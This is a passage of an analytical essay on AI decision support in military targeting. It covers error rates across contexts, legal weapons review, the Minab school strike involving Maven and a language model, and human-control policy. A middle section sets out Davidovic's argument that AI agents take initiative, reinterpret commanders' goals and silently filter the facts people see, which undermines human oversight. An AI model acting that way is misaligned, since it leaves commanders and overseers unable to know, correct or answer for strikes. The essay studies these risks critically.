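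A model that recognises objects learns whatever patterns separate one label from another in its training images. If most of the tanks in those images are among trees, the model may come to rely partly on the trees. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They call this brittleness, a rapid loss of performance outside the training data that can result from differences a person would consider irrelevant.

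Varied training data helps, but the tests have to be varied too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. After each test, engineers adjust the system to do better in the next one, gradually fitting it to European conditions. It may then get worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered them, and nobody will find out until someone uses it there.

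Even if a model recognises every kind of object equally well everywhere, the share of its flags that are wrong will vary from place to place. Suppose software flags 90% of military trucks and mistakenly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a supply road near the front, 660 of 900 trucks are military. The software flags 594 of them and 12 civilian trucks, so 2% of its flags are wrong. In a town behind the lines, only 300 of 900 trucks are military. The software flags 270 of them and 30 civilian trucks, so 10% of its flags are wrong. A tester who reported the 2% figure from the supply road would be accurate, but a commander in the town should expect five times as many errors per flag.

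War also changes the behaviour of the people a system is scoring. Lavender reportedly uses frequent changes of address as one sign that someone is a militant. In quieter times this might help distinguish militants in hiding from their neighbours, but when bombing drives whole districts from their homes, nearly everyone changes address. Militants who suspect that software is tracking their phones can also swap them or stop using them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) also describes deliberate deception, in which someone alters the look of a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military vehicle.

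Nobody could test a system in every context. In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) combine five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace) with five types of operation and three levels of conflict, which gives 75 contexts. They designed the framework for applying NATO's principles on responsible AI, and they acknowledge that many missions fit more than one category. But 75 contexts are far too few for estimating error rates. A strike on a warehouse in a crowded town and a strike on tanks in an empty desert count as the same context, because both are offensive land operations in high-intensity war. Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield.

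An armed force can check how a system performs in a new place before relying on it. If analysts thoroughly investigated 100 randomly chosen nominations, they would expect to find about 2 errors if the system's error rate were 2% and about 10 if it were 10%. If they paused the system whenever they found six or more errors, they would pause a system with a 2% error rate less than 2% of the time and one with a 10% rate about 94% of the time. The hard part is establishing whether each nomination was correct, which may take days or prove impossible. The only publicly known check of this kind on Lavender took place early in a war that kept changing.

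Human Rights Watch gives a legal reason to do this work before the first strike. Attackers can meet their duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm only if they can foresee, with sufficient confidence, how a system will perform in the circumstances where they use it. If they can't, Human Rights Watch argues, the attack breaches those duties even if it harms no civilians. This is a demanding reading of the law, and its practical effect depends heavily on how much confidence counts as sufficient.

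### Battlefield data from another war

Real combat footage is scarce, so armed forces want to use footage from other countries. In March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train AI on the country's battlefield data, including millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). In August, Britain signed an agreement that will make it the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs platform (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The images show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones.

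Ukraine's defence ministry has said that systems trained on this data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. That figure does not include how often the systems flag something that isn't a target.

Ukraine's battlefield data is very well suited to a British unit preparing to fight Russian forces in Estonia, and Ukraine keeps updating it. The same data could mislead a unit fighting insurgents in a Middle Eastern city. Tanks look much the same in both places, but people's clothes, tools and habits differ. If most of the people filmed near Ukraine's front are soldiers, a model trained on that footage may learn to classify anyone crouching by a wall with a long object as a soldier. In a city, it could then misidentify a plumber at work as a soldier.

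Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing systems meant for another. Using such data is probably more dangerous in testing than in training. Engineers can correct a model trained on Ukrainian images by adding images from the new conflict, but a test that uses only Ukrainian images measures the error rate for Ukraine, however many images it includes.

### From sorting to nominating

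A system's intended use is the task for which people designed, tested and approved it. Wood and colleagues treat processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses with distinct challenges. One reason to separate them is that a good sorting tool can be a poor source of nominations. Designers of a sorting tool want analysts to miss as little as possible, so they let it flag many irrelevant items. Suppose it picks out 200 of 10,000 intercepted calls, and 40 of the 200 matter. Analysts have 98% fewer calls to listen to and can quickly dismiss the 160 that don't matter. If a busy office treats the 200 callers as nominations, 80% of its nominations will be wrong, even though the tool is working as designed.

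An office can start using a language model to nominate targets without anyone deciding to. Staff watching the warehouse might ask the model to summarise intercepted calls. A week later, an officer asks it which buildings the callers mention most, and then which ten of those look most like supply depots. Someone copies the ten into target folders. Each request was reasonable, and no engineer changed the software.

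Assaad and Dorsey call such changes "intention creep". Their example is Maven, a video analysis system that operators turned to targeting by experimenting with it. Soldiers who experiment often find uses that the designers missed, and an army that forbade experimenting would lose a good deal. But a new use is a reason to test the system for that use, and the approval for the old use doesn't cover it.

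General-purpose language models make this slide easier because they never had one intended use. The same kind of model can summarise a supply report and rank targets. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces in Iran used Maven together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions.

### Whether legal review covers these systems

States have an established procedure for examining new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

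Although software that recommends targets is not a weapon, Buchan concludes that it is a means of warfare, a term that covers equipment with a direct impact on a force's ability to attack. Gospel and Lavender qualify because they help people find targets, even though people make the final decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify.

In Buchan's view, a state that develops surveillance software for its police must review the software once it sees a military application. This reasoning suggests that a general-purpose language model that drafts letters for a defence ministry needs no review until the ministry considers using it to find or rank targets. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, writing in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), support a similar "functional" approach, in which reviewers ask whether international law regulates what a system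 does, without dwelling on whether it counts as a weapon.

In practice the procedure has large gaps. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined, though both conduct reviews. American policy requires reviews only for weapons and weapon systems. A targeting sensor built into a missile system would fall under that policy, but Maven might not, because a person decides whether to fire a missile on its recommendation. The US military, which relies on Maven, may therefore have no duty under its own policy to give it this kind of review.

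A state must also decide when a changed system needs another review. Buchan would require one after a material change. The state would have to review network defense software again if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into the attackers' own networks, but it would not have to review a drone again because it was made lighter. This standard is hard to apply when only the use changes, as when the office began taking nominations from a language model without changing the software. Britain's policy, which Buchan quotes, handles this better because any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review, though someone still has to notice the change and report it.

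Updates create a different difficulty because they can change a system after it has been reviewed. Assaad and Dorsey think a single review before deployment is no longer enough for systems that keep learning, whereas Buchan rejects continuous review. Goussac and Liivoja compare acquiring some AI systems to buying a service, which keeps changing after the contract begins. The supplier may also hold much of the performance data that reviewers need, and contracts or trade secrets can restrict sharing.

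A legal review can probably deal with context best by setting conditions on use. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of those limits. A reviewer could similarly approve the truck-recognition software for supply roads near the front and require a new test before anyone uses it in a town.

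Reviewers assess a system's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse. Partly for this reason, Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could pass a formal review; in their view, the trouble lay mainly in how the military used them. But if commanders plan from the start to allow 20 seconds for each name, a 20-second check is the expected use, and the reviewer should assess that. This rule would have been harder to apply to Lavender, because the military reportedly switched to quick checks only after the war had begun. An earlier review could have approved a much more careful procedure.

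### How the changes multiply

A wider war can bring a new context, more targets and hastier reviews all at once. In the formula for wrong approvals, the effects of these three changes multiply. The figures below are illustrative:

| What changes | Nominations | Share wrong | Share of errors missed | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 2% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Only the volume | 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 4 |
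| Only the context | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Only the quality of review | 100 | 2% | 60% | 1.2 |
| All of them | 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 60 |

Adding up the extra mistakes from each change separately would give a total of 6.4 wrong approvals. The actual number is 60, or 150 times the original figure, because the increases multiply (10 × 5 × 3 = 150). An armed force could have separate offices responsible for the software's accuracy, staffing and the pace of strikes. Each could report a tolerable deterioration without anyone calculating the combined effect.

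The changes also tend to cause one another. A larger list leaves less time for each name, and reviewers who trusted the software in the old context may keep trusting it in the new one. They may also know the new area less well, so an odd detail that would once have made them suspicious no longer does.

The rejection rate is only a weak warning to commanders. At first, reviewers catch 1.6 errors in 100 nominations, so they reject 1.6% of the list, leaving aside any good targets they reject by mistake. After the changes, they catch 40 errors in 1,000 and reject 4%. A commander would see the rejection rate rise to two and a half times its earlier level and might conclude that the reviewers were doing their job, even though the share of approved targets that are wrong has risen from 0.4% to about 6%.

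Because the factors multiply, restoring any one of them reduces the total number of wrong approvals. In the worst case, returning to the old standard of review would cut the number from 60 to 20, returning to a familiar context would cut it to 12, and going back to 100 nominations would cut it to 6.

### When an AI agent reads the context

In all these cases, a person could in principle notice that the context had changed. An analyst who knows the town might recognise the trucks as a bakery's. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that AI agents would take over this task too.

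The argument concerns agents that fuse data, analyse intelligence or manage a battle. Data fusion means combining reports from many sources into one picture. For example, if a radar measures a truck's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures 38, the agent has to work out whether they are tracking one truck or two. Davidovic starts with Lattice, a product of the defence company Anduril that connects sensors and weapons and can recommend actions. There is no public evidence that a language model runs Lattice, and Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far such uses have gone. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its later dispute with Anthropic revealed how widely the US military already used language models.

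Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful and that also move judgment away from people:

- Initiative. The agent can send a drone for another look, accept a lower level of confidence or ask a person for help. Even if engineers write rules about when it must ask, the language model interprets those rules.
- Interpretation. The agent can combine a drone's count of four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy", and treat a discrepancy as significant in itself. People may be unable to trace how it did so.
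- Goal-seeking. Given an order to keep control of the air over a sector, the agent breaks it into smaller goals and reorders them as events unfold. In doing so it can alter what the commander meant.
- Dynamic memory. The agent may treat a quiet sector as dangerous because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. Two situations that look identical to an officer can then produce different results, and the officer may not know whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

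These features also let the agent define the context for the rest of the system. In one of Davidovic's examples, the language model writes a description such as "we are now tracking trucks in an off-grid area" and passes it to the components that clean and filter the data. If the area is really a town during a power cut, those components will work from the wrong description, and the commander may see only the finished map.

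The argument then runs as follows:

1. People disagree about why human judgment matters, but at a minimum it should be part of the ordinary explanation and justification of why a strike happened.
2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why one target is hit and another is not.
3. When agents do this work, initiative and interpretation pass from people to the system.

Davidovic concludes that human judgment in these steps becomes ineffective, and that such agents are incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that states have discussed at the United Nations. This conclusion applies only to some agents, and others may leave people in control.

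One objection is that people already exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but replies that their intentions stop explaining the outcome once it is far enough removed from them. On this view, an agent that creates its own sub-goals and changes its plans based on memory is too far removed. This reply is convincing for an agent with a broad task and many tools. It is less convincing for an agent that may only compare two sensors over one stretch of road, because the designers' choices still explain most of what happens. The captain who switches on the ship's gun also acts in advance, which is acceptable because the gun's task is narrow.

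Another objection is that people could supervise the agents. Davidovic takes this seriously but finds it hard to imagine how anyone could oversee so many rapid steps, even afterwards, without using AI. People would then be judging whether one agent was monitoring another properly, which is different work from judging whether a building holds rockets. Davidovic leaves open whether that would be enough. Davidovic seems too pessimistic about checks after the event, since an analyst could read the full record of 50 decisions out of 10,000. Such a sample would reveal frequent faults, but it would probably miss a rare one and would come too late for people the faults had already harmed.

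Davidovic uses an analogy to answer the most common objection, that a person still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene of a murder and that the accused owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that proves the accused was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges the accused, but the officer's selection of evidence is the main explanation for the wrongful charge. A commander who reasons well from facts that an AI agent selected is in the same position as the prosecutor.

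The analogy is persuasive, but it also applies to human analysts, who have always decided which facts reach the commander. However, a prosecutor can question the officer, and the officer can be punished for hiding the video. When an agent omits a fact, there may be no person who knew about it and chose to leave it out. Davidovic's argument therefore depends more on whether people set the filter's rules tightly enough to answer for what it leaves out than on filtering itself, which every army needs.

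Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic because armed forces and companies are already adopting them. Davidovic's more immediate advice is to stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard where it cannot work. Final human sign-off in those cases is "window dressing" and can distract from better testing, fixed limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and other protections.

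### Handlers for systems nobody fully understands

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, is more hopeful about using systems whose workings people can't see. Soldiers have long relied on dogs without understanding how dogs think, and Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI should think of themselves as handlers too. Their trust would rest on familiarity, much as an owner may trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would.

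Wood uses the example of two Labradors told to fetch something to show why training matters. The one trained for hunting runs straight at it, while the one trained to guide a blind person first makes sure the person is safe. A handler who was there for the training knows which response to expect. Wood therefore wants handlers to take part in training an AI system, learn what data went into it, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether to use the system, be responsible for halting a strike that seemed too dangerous, and answer for what the system did. Afterwards, they would help diagnose its mistakes.

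This proposal is a good response to the problem of context. A handler who has watched the truck-recognition software fail in towns has a reason not to use it there, even without knowing why it fails. The proposal also makes clear who is responsible.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add a rule for when to use such systems. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and argue that a commander should use an opaque system only when doing without it would leave too little judgment for the decisions ahead. For example, a commander facing attacks on several fronts might let the system intercept missiles and drones to keep enough attention for everything else. The commander should first look for a more predictable system or a subordinate with time to spare. A commander who lacks a minimal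 understanding of the system should not use it, and one who understands it only a little should limit where and for how long it operates.

The rule works well when the enemy causes the overload. If the commander's own demand for targets causes it, the commander could preserve human judgment by asking for fewer targets, without new software. The rule also depends on overloaded people recognising that they are overloaded. Wood and Rebera acknowledge this danger, and would have superiors withhold opaque systems from commanders who cannot judge their own limits.

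Wood concedes that the comparison with dogs is limited in important ways. One failure can spread across many networked weapons, whereas a dog's mistake is usually confined to that dog. An AI error is also more likely to indicate a wider fault, and commanders cannot be certain how even a very familiar system will behave in a new environment. This last limit matters most here, because commanders most need to know how a system will behave when the environment is new.

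Handlers also need to find out when they were wrong. A dog handler knows at once if the dog bites the wrong man, but an analyst who approves a strike on the wrong man may never learn of the mistake, especially if the assessment after the strike records only that the building collapsed. Without that feedback, long experience could produce confidence without skill. Updates also make users less familiar with a system. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone can fully review the old version, and an agent with dynamic memory can change between missions. It is also hard to see how Maven's more than 100,000 users could all take part in training it.

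Davidovic and Wood disagree less about simple systems than about complex ones. Davidovic accepts that human involvement can reduce the risks of object-recognition software in one-way attack drones, which is close to the kind of system a handler could get to know. An agent that combines intelligence from hundreds of sources is much harder to get to know, because its output looks coherent and plausible even when it contains mistakes. Suppose an agent planning the strike on the warehouse recorded two weeks ago that the repair shop next door had closed, and the shop has since reopened. A handler who had worked with the agent for months might send someone to look, knowing that it rarely rechecks such notes, while an officer new to the agent would see an empty building on the map.

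## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Classes were in session, and the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. An American target database still listed the school as part of the base.

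The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A week after the strike, an Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that Israel was not aware of any strikes of its own in the area. According to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command ordered an investigation in March and conceded on 19 May that it had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. By early December 2026 the Pentagon had not released the report.

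Most of what the public knows about the investigation therefore comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times in September. Some of its sources took part in the inquiry, so they should know what it found, but they said there were limits on what they could share. The evidence about the building and the missiles is firmer, because outsiders have examined satellite images and video.

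### A school in the database as a base

Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images show that separate walls and entrances were complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

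The earliest known chance to prevent the strike came in 2019, when an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier newspaper reports. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit agency pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

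The analyst could see that the site had changed but may not have known that anyone was planning to strike it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, could have corrected the entry, but the people responsible may never have seen the note. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry was still examining why the entry had not been changed.

The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because images from 2019 should have shown the walls and playground that were visible in 2018. The images may have been older or less clear than the report suggests, or staff expecting a military building may not have recognised the school in them.

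### From the target list to Maven

The base was probably on a list of Iranian targets the United States had built up over decades. As the war approached, planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's naval division was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day.

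In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the operation's objectives. People involved in the inquiry said that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Its users could have questioned the site, but their screens presumably showed a Guard facility of the kind the planners had asked for. The slower process might not have exposed the mistake, since staff can rank a target without checking what it is, but it would have given them more time to notice something odd.

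According to the officials, some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If this is right, they made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the information was sound.

### The checks before approval

A legal analysis in Just Security recounts reports that Central Command officers created the strike's coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data without comparing it with current images or intelligence. They had perhaps the best chance to stop the strike, because a recent satellite image would have shown them a playground.

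*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites military experts who said reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images of the site. But a reviewer who saw only the outdated information had little reason to ask. Commanders can also request target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official considered skipping it on the first day of a campaign unthinkable, but nobody has established publicly whether Central Command requested it.

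According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN's sources made the more serious allegation that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets for reasons of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If so, those commanders knew that some of their information was unreliable and could have delayed strikes on the affected targets. The published accounts do not establish that anyone warned them about this building.

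The Pentagon had another check until shortly before the war. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, it created teams to reduce civilian harm. Their work included mapping where civilians were and proposing less dangerous ways to attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

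Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The inquiry officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, so even the one remaining specialist apparently had no chance to object. At 20 minutes per target, one person would have needed about 42 working days to review the first day's 1,000 targets.

The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. A review seems more likely to have done so than another look at the target file, because someone who maps the civilians around a base begins by looking for schools and homes. In March, Human Rights Watch listed these teams among the safeguards that American forces had added in recent years, along with using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was lawful before approving it.

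### Approval and the strike

Lawyers and commanders could still have rejected the target. Military Times reports that Claude, the language model inside Maven, drafted legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer who read a justification based on the database entry would have seen a lawful attack on a naval facility. Officials have not said who approved the Minab strike, what that person saw or how long the decision took. Cooper says that people made the final decisions about what to hit, and no published evidence contradicts him.

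The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Bloomberg's account does not include this claim. If it is correct, someone had newer information about the site than the old database entry. That might explain the hurry, but it would also have been a good reason to look at the building again.

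The launch crew was the last group that could have refused, and probably knew the least about the site. The UN mission puts the strike between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., while Just Security puts it between about 10:00 and 10:45. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. Soon after, the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

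Nobody has published a final count of the dead. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, which Shalev breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, although those numbers add up to 155. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and the UN mission's figure is at least 156. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 95 wounded.

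Other sources give higher figures. Five UN human rights experts, separate from the fact-finding mission, wrote in a July letter published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026) that they had received information about at least 168 deaths. An Iranian deputy justice minister also gave the figure of 168 in Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*. Foreign Policy in Focus found that figures in Iranian authorities' statements ranged from 155 to more than 175. The figures around 156 seem more reliable because they come with a breakdown of the victims.

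### Old data or too much faith in software?

Albergotti's March article for the news site Semafor blamed people for the strike. Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, had no inside knowledge but reached a similar conclusion in Military Times. He thought the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates it was given, which would make the strike a targeting failure and not an AI malfunction.

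Bloomberg's sources agreed about the old data but described a cascade of preventable failures that also included overreliance on AI, compressed planning and the staff cuts. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

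Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true, because Maven could have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check that nobody had built. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former officials similarly told O'Connor (2026) that the systems largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than Semafor's on this point. Its sources included people inside the inquiry, and they spoke after investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Semafor's article appeared less than three weeks after the attack. But military officials have an interest in sharing the blame with a contractor, just as Palantir has an interest in avoiding it. Confirming the claim about what staff expected from Maven would require the interview records, which remain secret.

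*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Opinio Juris considers the question of whether AI made the decision too narrow, because it treats AI as a separate source of error when the software was part of a larger targeting process. This usefully corrects the early debate, since software that recommends a wrongly labelled building can contribute to a strike without misidentifying anything itself.

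### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council created the fact-finding mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. In its September 2026 report, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a stray missile. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and had acted recklessly, knowing of a substantial risk that the building was civilian.

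The physical evidence is strong. Investigators had satellite images, videos and an analysis of the munitions, and weapons specialists confirmed that the missile was a Tomahawk. They also interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which covers Iran's own abuses too. The evidence about what American officers knew is weaker. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. To explain the strike on the school, the mission cited civil society groups that considered failed verification and outdated intelligence the most likely causes (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*).

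The finding that the United States failed to verify the target is easier to defend. The school had been there for years and the United States chose when to start the war, so planners at Central Command could have asked for a recent photograph days before the strike. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that haste can lead to errors, but she distinguished rushing to hit planned targets from making decisions while responding to an attack.

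Recklessness is harder to prove because it requires that someone knew of the risk. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew that the site had changed, but that does not mean a commander knew in 2026. CNN's report of ignored warnings would be much better evidence, particularly if investigators could connect them to the people who approved this target. A criminal court would need proof about a specific person, which is a higher standard than the mission's "reasonable grounds".

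In June, President Trump said that nobody had purposefully attacked the school. Even if true, this would not rebut the mission's report, whose conclusions did not require that anyone wanted to kill children. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Would more AI checking have helped?

A simple automated check probably could have found the school. Reuters found it even in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts have suggested comparing every target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Minab was an unusually easy case for such a check because the building did not move and its owners were not hiding what it was.

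The workload would depend on the number of false alarms. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes five civilian buildings, and software flags all five along with 5% of the real military sites. Staff would have about 55 flags to investigate. At an hour each, seven people could do this in one eight-hour shift. But military bases often have shops, clinics and homes nearby. If the software flagged 30% of the military sites for that reason, there would be about 300 flags, and investigating them in one shift would take 38 people. A commander in a hurry might then raise the threshold for a warning or tell staff to skip the less obvious flags.

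More AI would also do little about a warning that commanders chose to ignore. A person had already noticed in 2019 what the software would be looking for. A check that drew only on the main database would have repeated the database's mistake. Even if a check had found the school, someone with the authority to remove the target would still have had to do so. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career field and said he could barely find people to fill jobs in it as early as 2017.

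Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies, but judging how well they work would require figures for missed errors and false alarms.

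These changes address the mistake at Minab directly, but Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst uses it to reject a wrongly labelled building, someone must also fix the original entry, or the building could appear on another list. Staff who know that Maven now checks for stale data will also have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike. The reported changes do not include rebuilding the civilian-harm teams, and in August *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) still described a rapid reversal of that work.

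The military has also limited who can learn from the mistake. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a few officers see information from the inquiry's interviews, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used it. As of early July, military leaders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One source said this review could not take place during the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when press reports of a similar review contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

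### Where human control failed

Minab is strong evidence that people can formally control a strike without knowing what they are attacking. Unlike the clerk with only a name and a score, the staff at Central Command had ways to find out, but the analyst's doubts never reached the people who decided, and the specialists most likely to look for civilians had no part in the planning. If the officials' account is accurate, commanders created the time pressure themselves, and some staff relied on Maven for a check it was not intended to perform.

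The case does not show computer vision mistaking a school for a base, or an autonomous weapon choosing its own target. No published account describes a reviewer who saw signs of a school and approved the strike because Maven recommended it, so Minab is weak evidence for that kind of automation bias. It is also hard to say how much the number of targets mattered, because the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years, through several reviews, when there was no rush to finish a list of 1,000 targets. A slower campaign without Maven could have hit the same school if nobody had compared the entry with a recent image.

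## Who sets the limits: law, treaty talks and contracts

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. It does not specify how long the check should take or that it must include a recent satellite image, which would have exposed the mistake at Minab. A government's own policy, a new treaty, or a software supplier's contract can set more specific limits. Officials, diplomats and judges argued over all three in 2026, mostly in relation to autonomous weapons, although the software involved at Minab was decision support.

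### What the official wordings demand

The US standard dates from November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the directive, designers of autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. This requirement concerns design, so a weapon can meet it even if nobody then exercises that judgment. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation.

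The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised weapons that defend crews and bases against sudden or massed attacks, and this exemption would cover the ship's gun.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. It is unclear from public reports whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for modest changes to the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a larger omission, that the directive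 does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it.

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits in advance. NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

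The UN expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Adding "control" could make the standard stricter, since a person can judge a situation well and still have no influence over what the weapon does next. But Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair had already asked delegates whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. If they can, the captain who switches on the gun at sea meets both the UN standard and the American one.

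The American, British and UN wordings don't cover the clerk who approves names in 20 seconds, because they concern weapons and the clerk uses decision support. NATO's principles apply, since they cover all the alliance's military uses of AI. But they would rule out the 20-second check only if someone with authority decided that 20 seconds was not "appropriate".

### What the UN experts agreed

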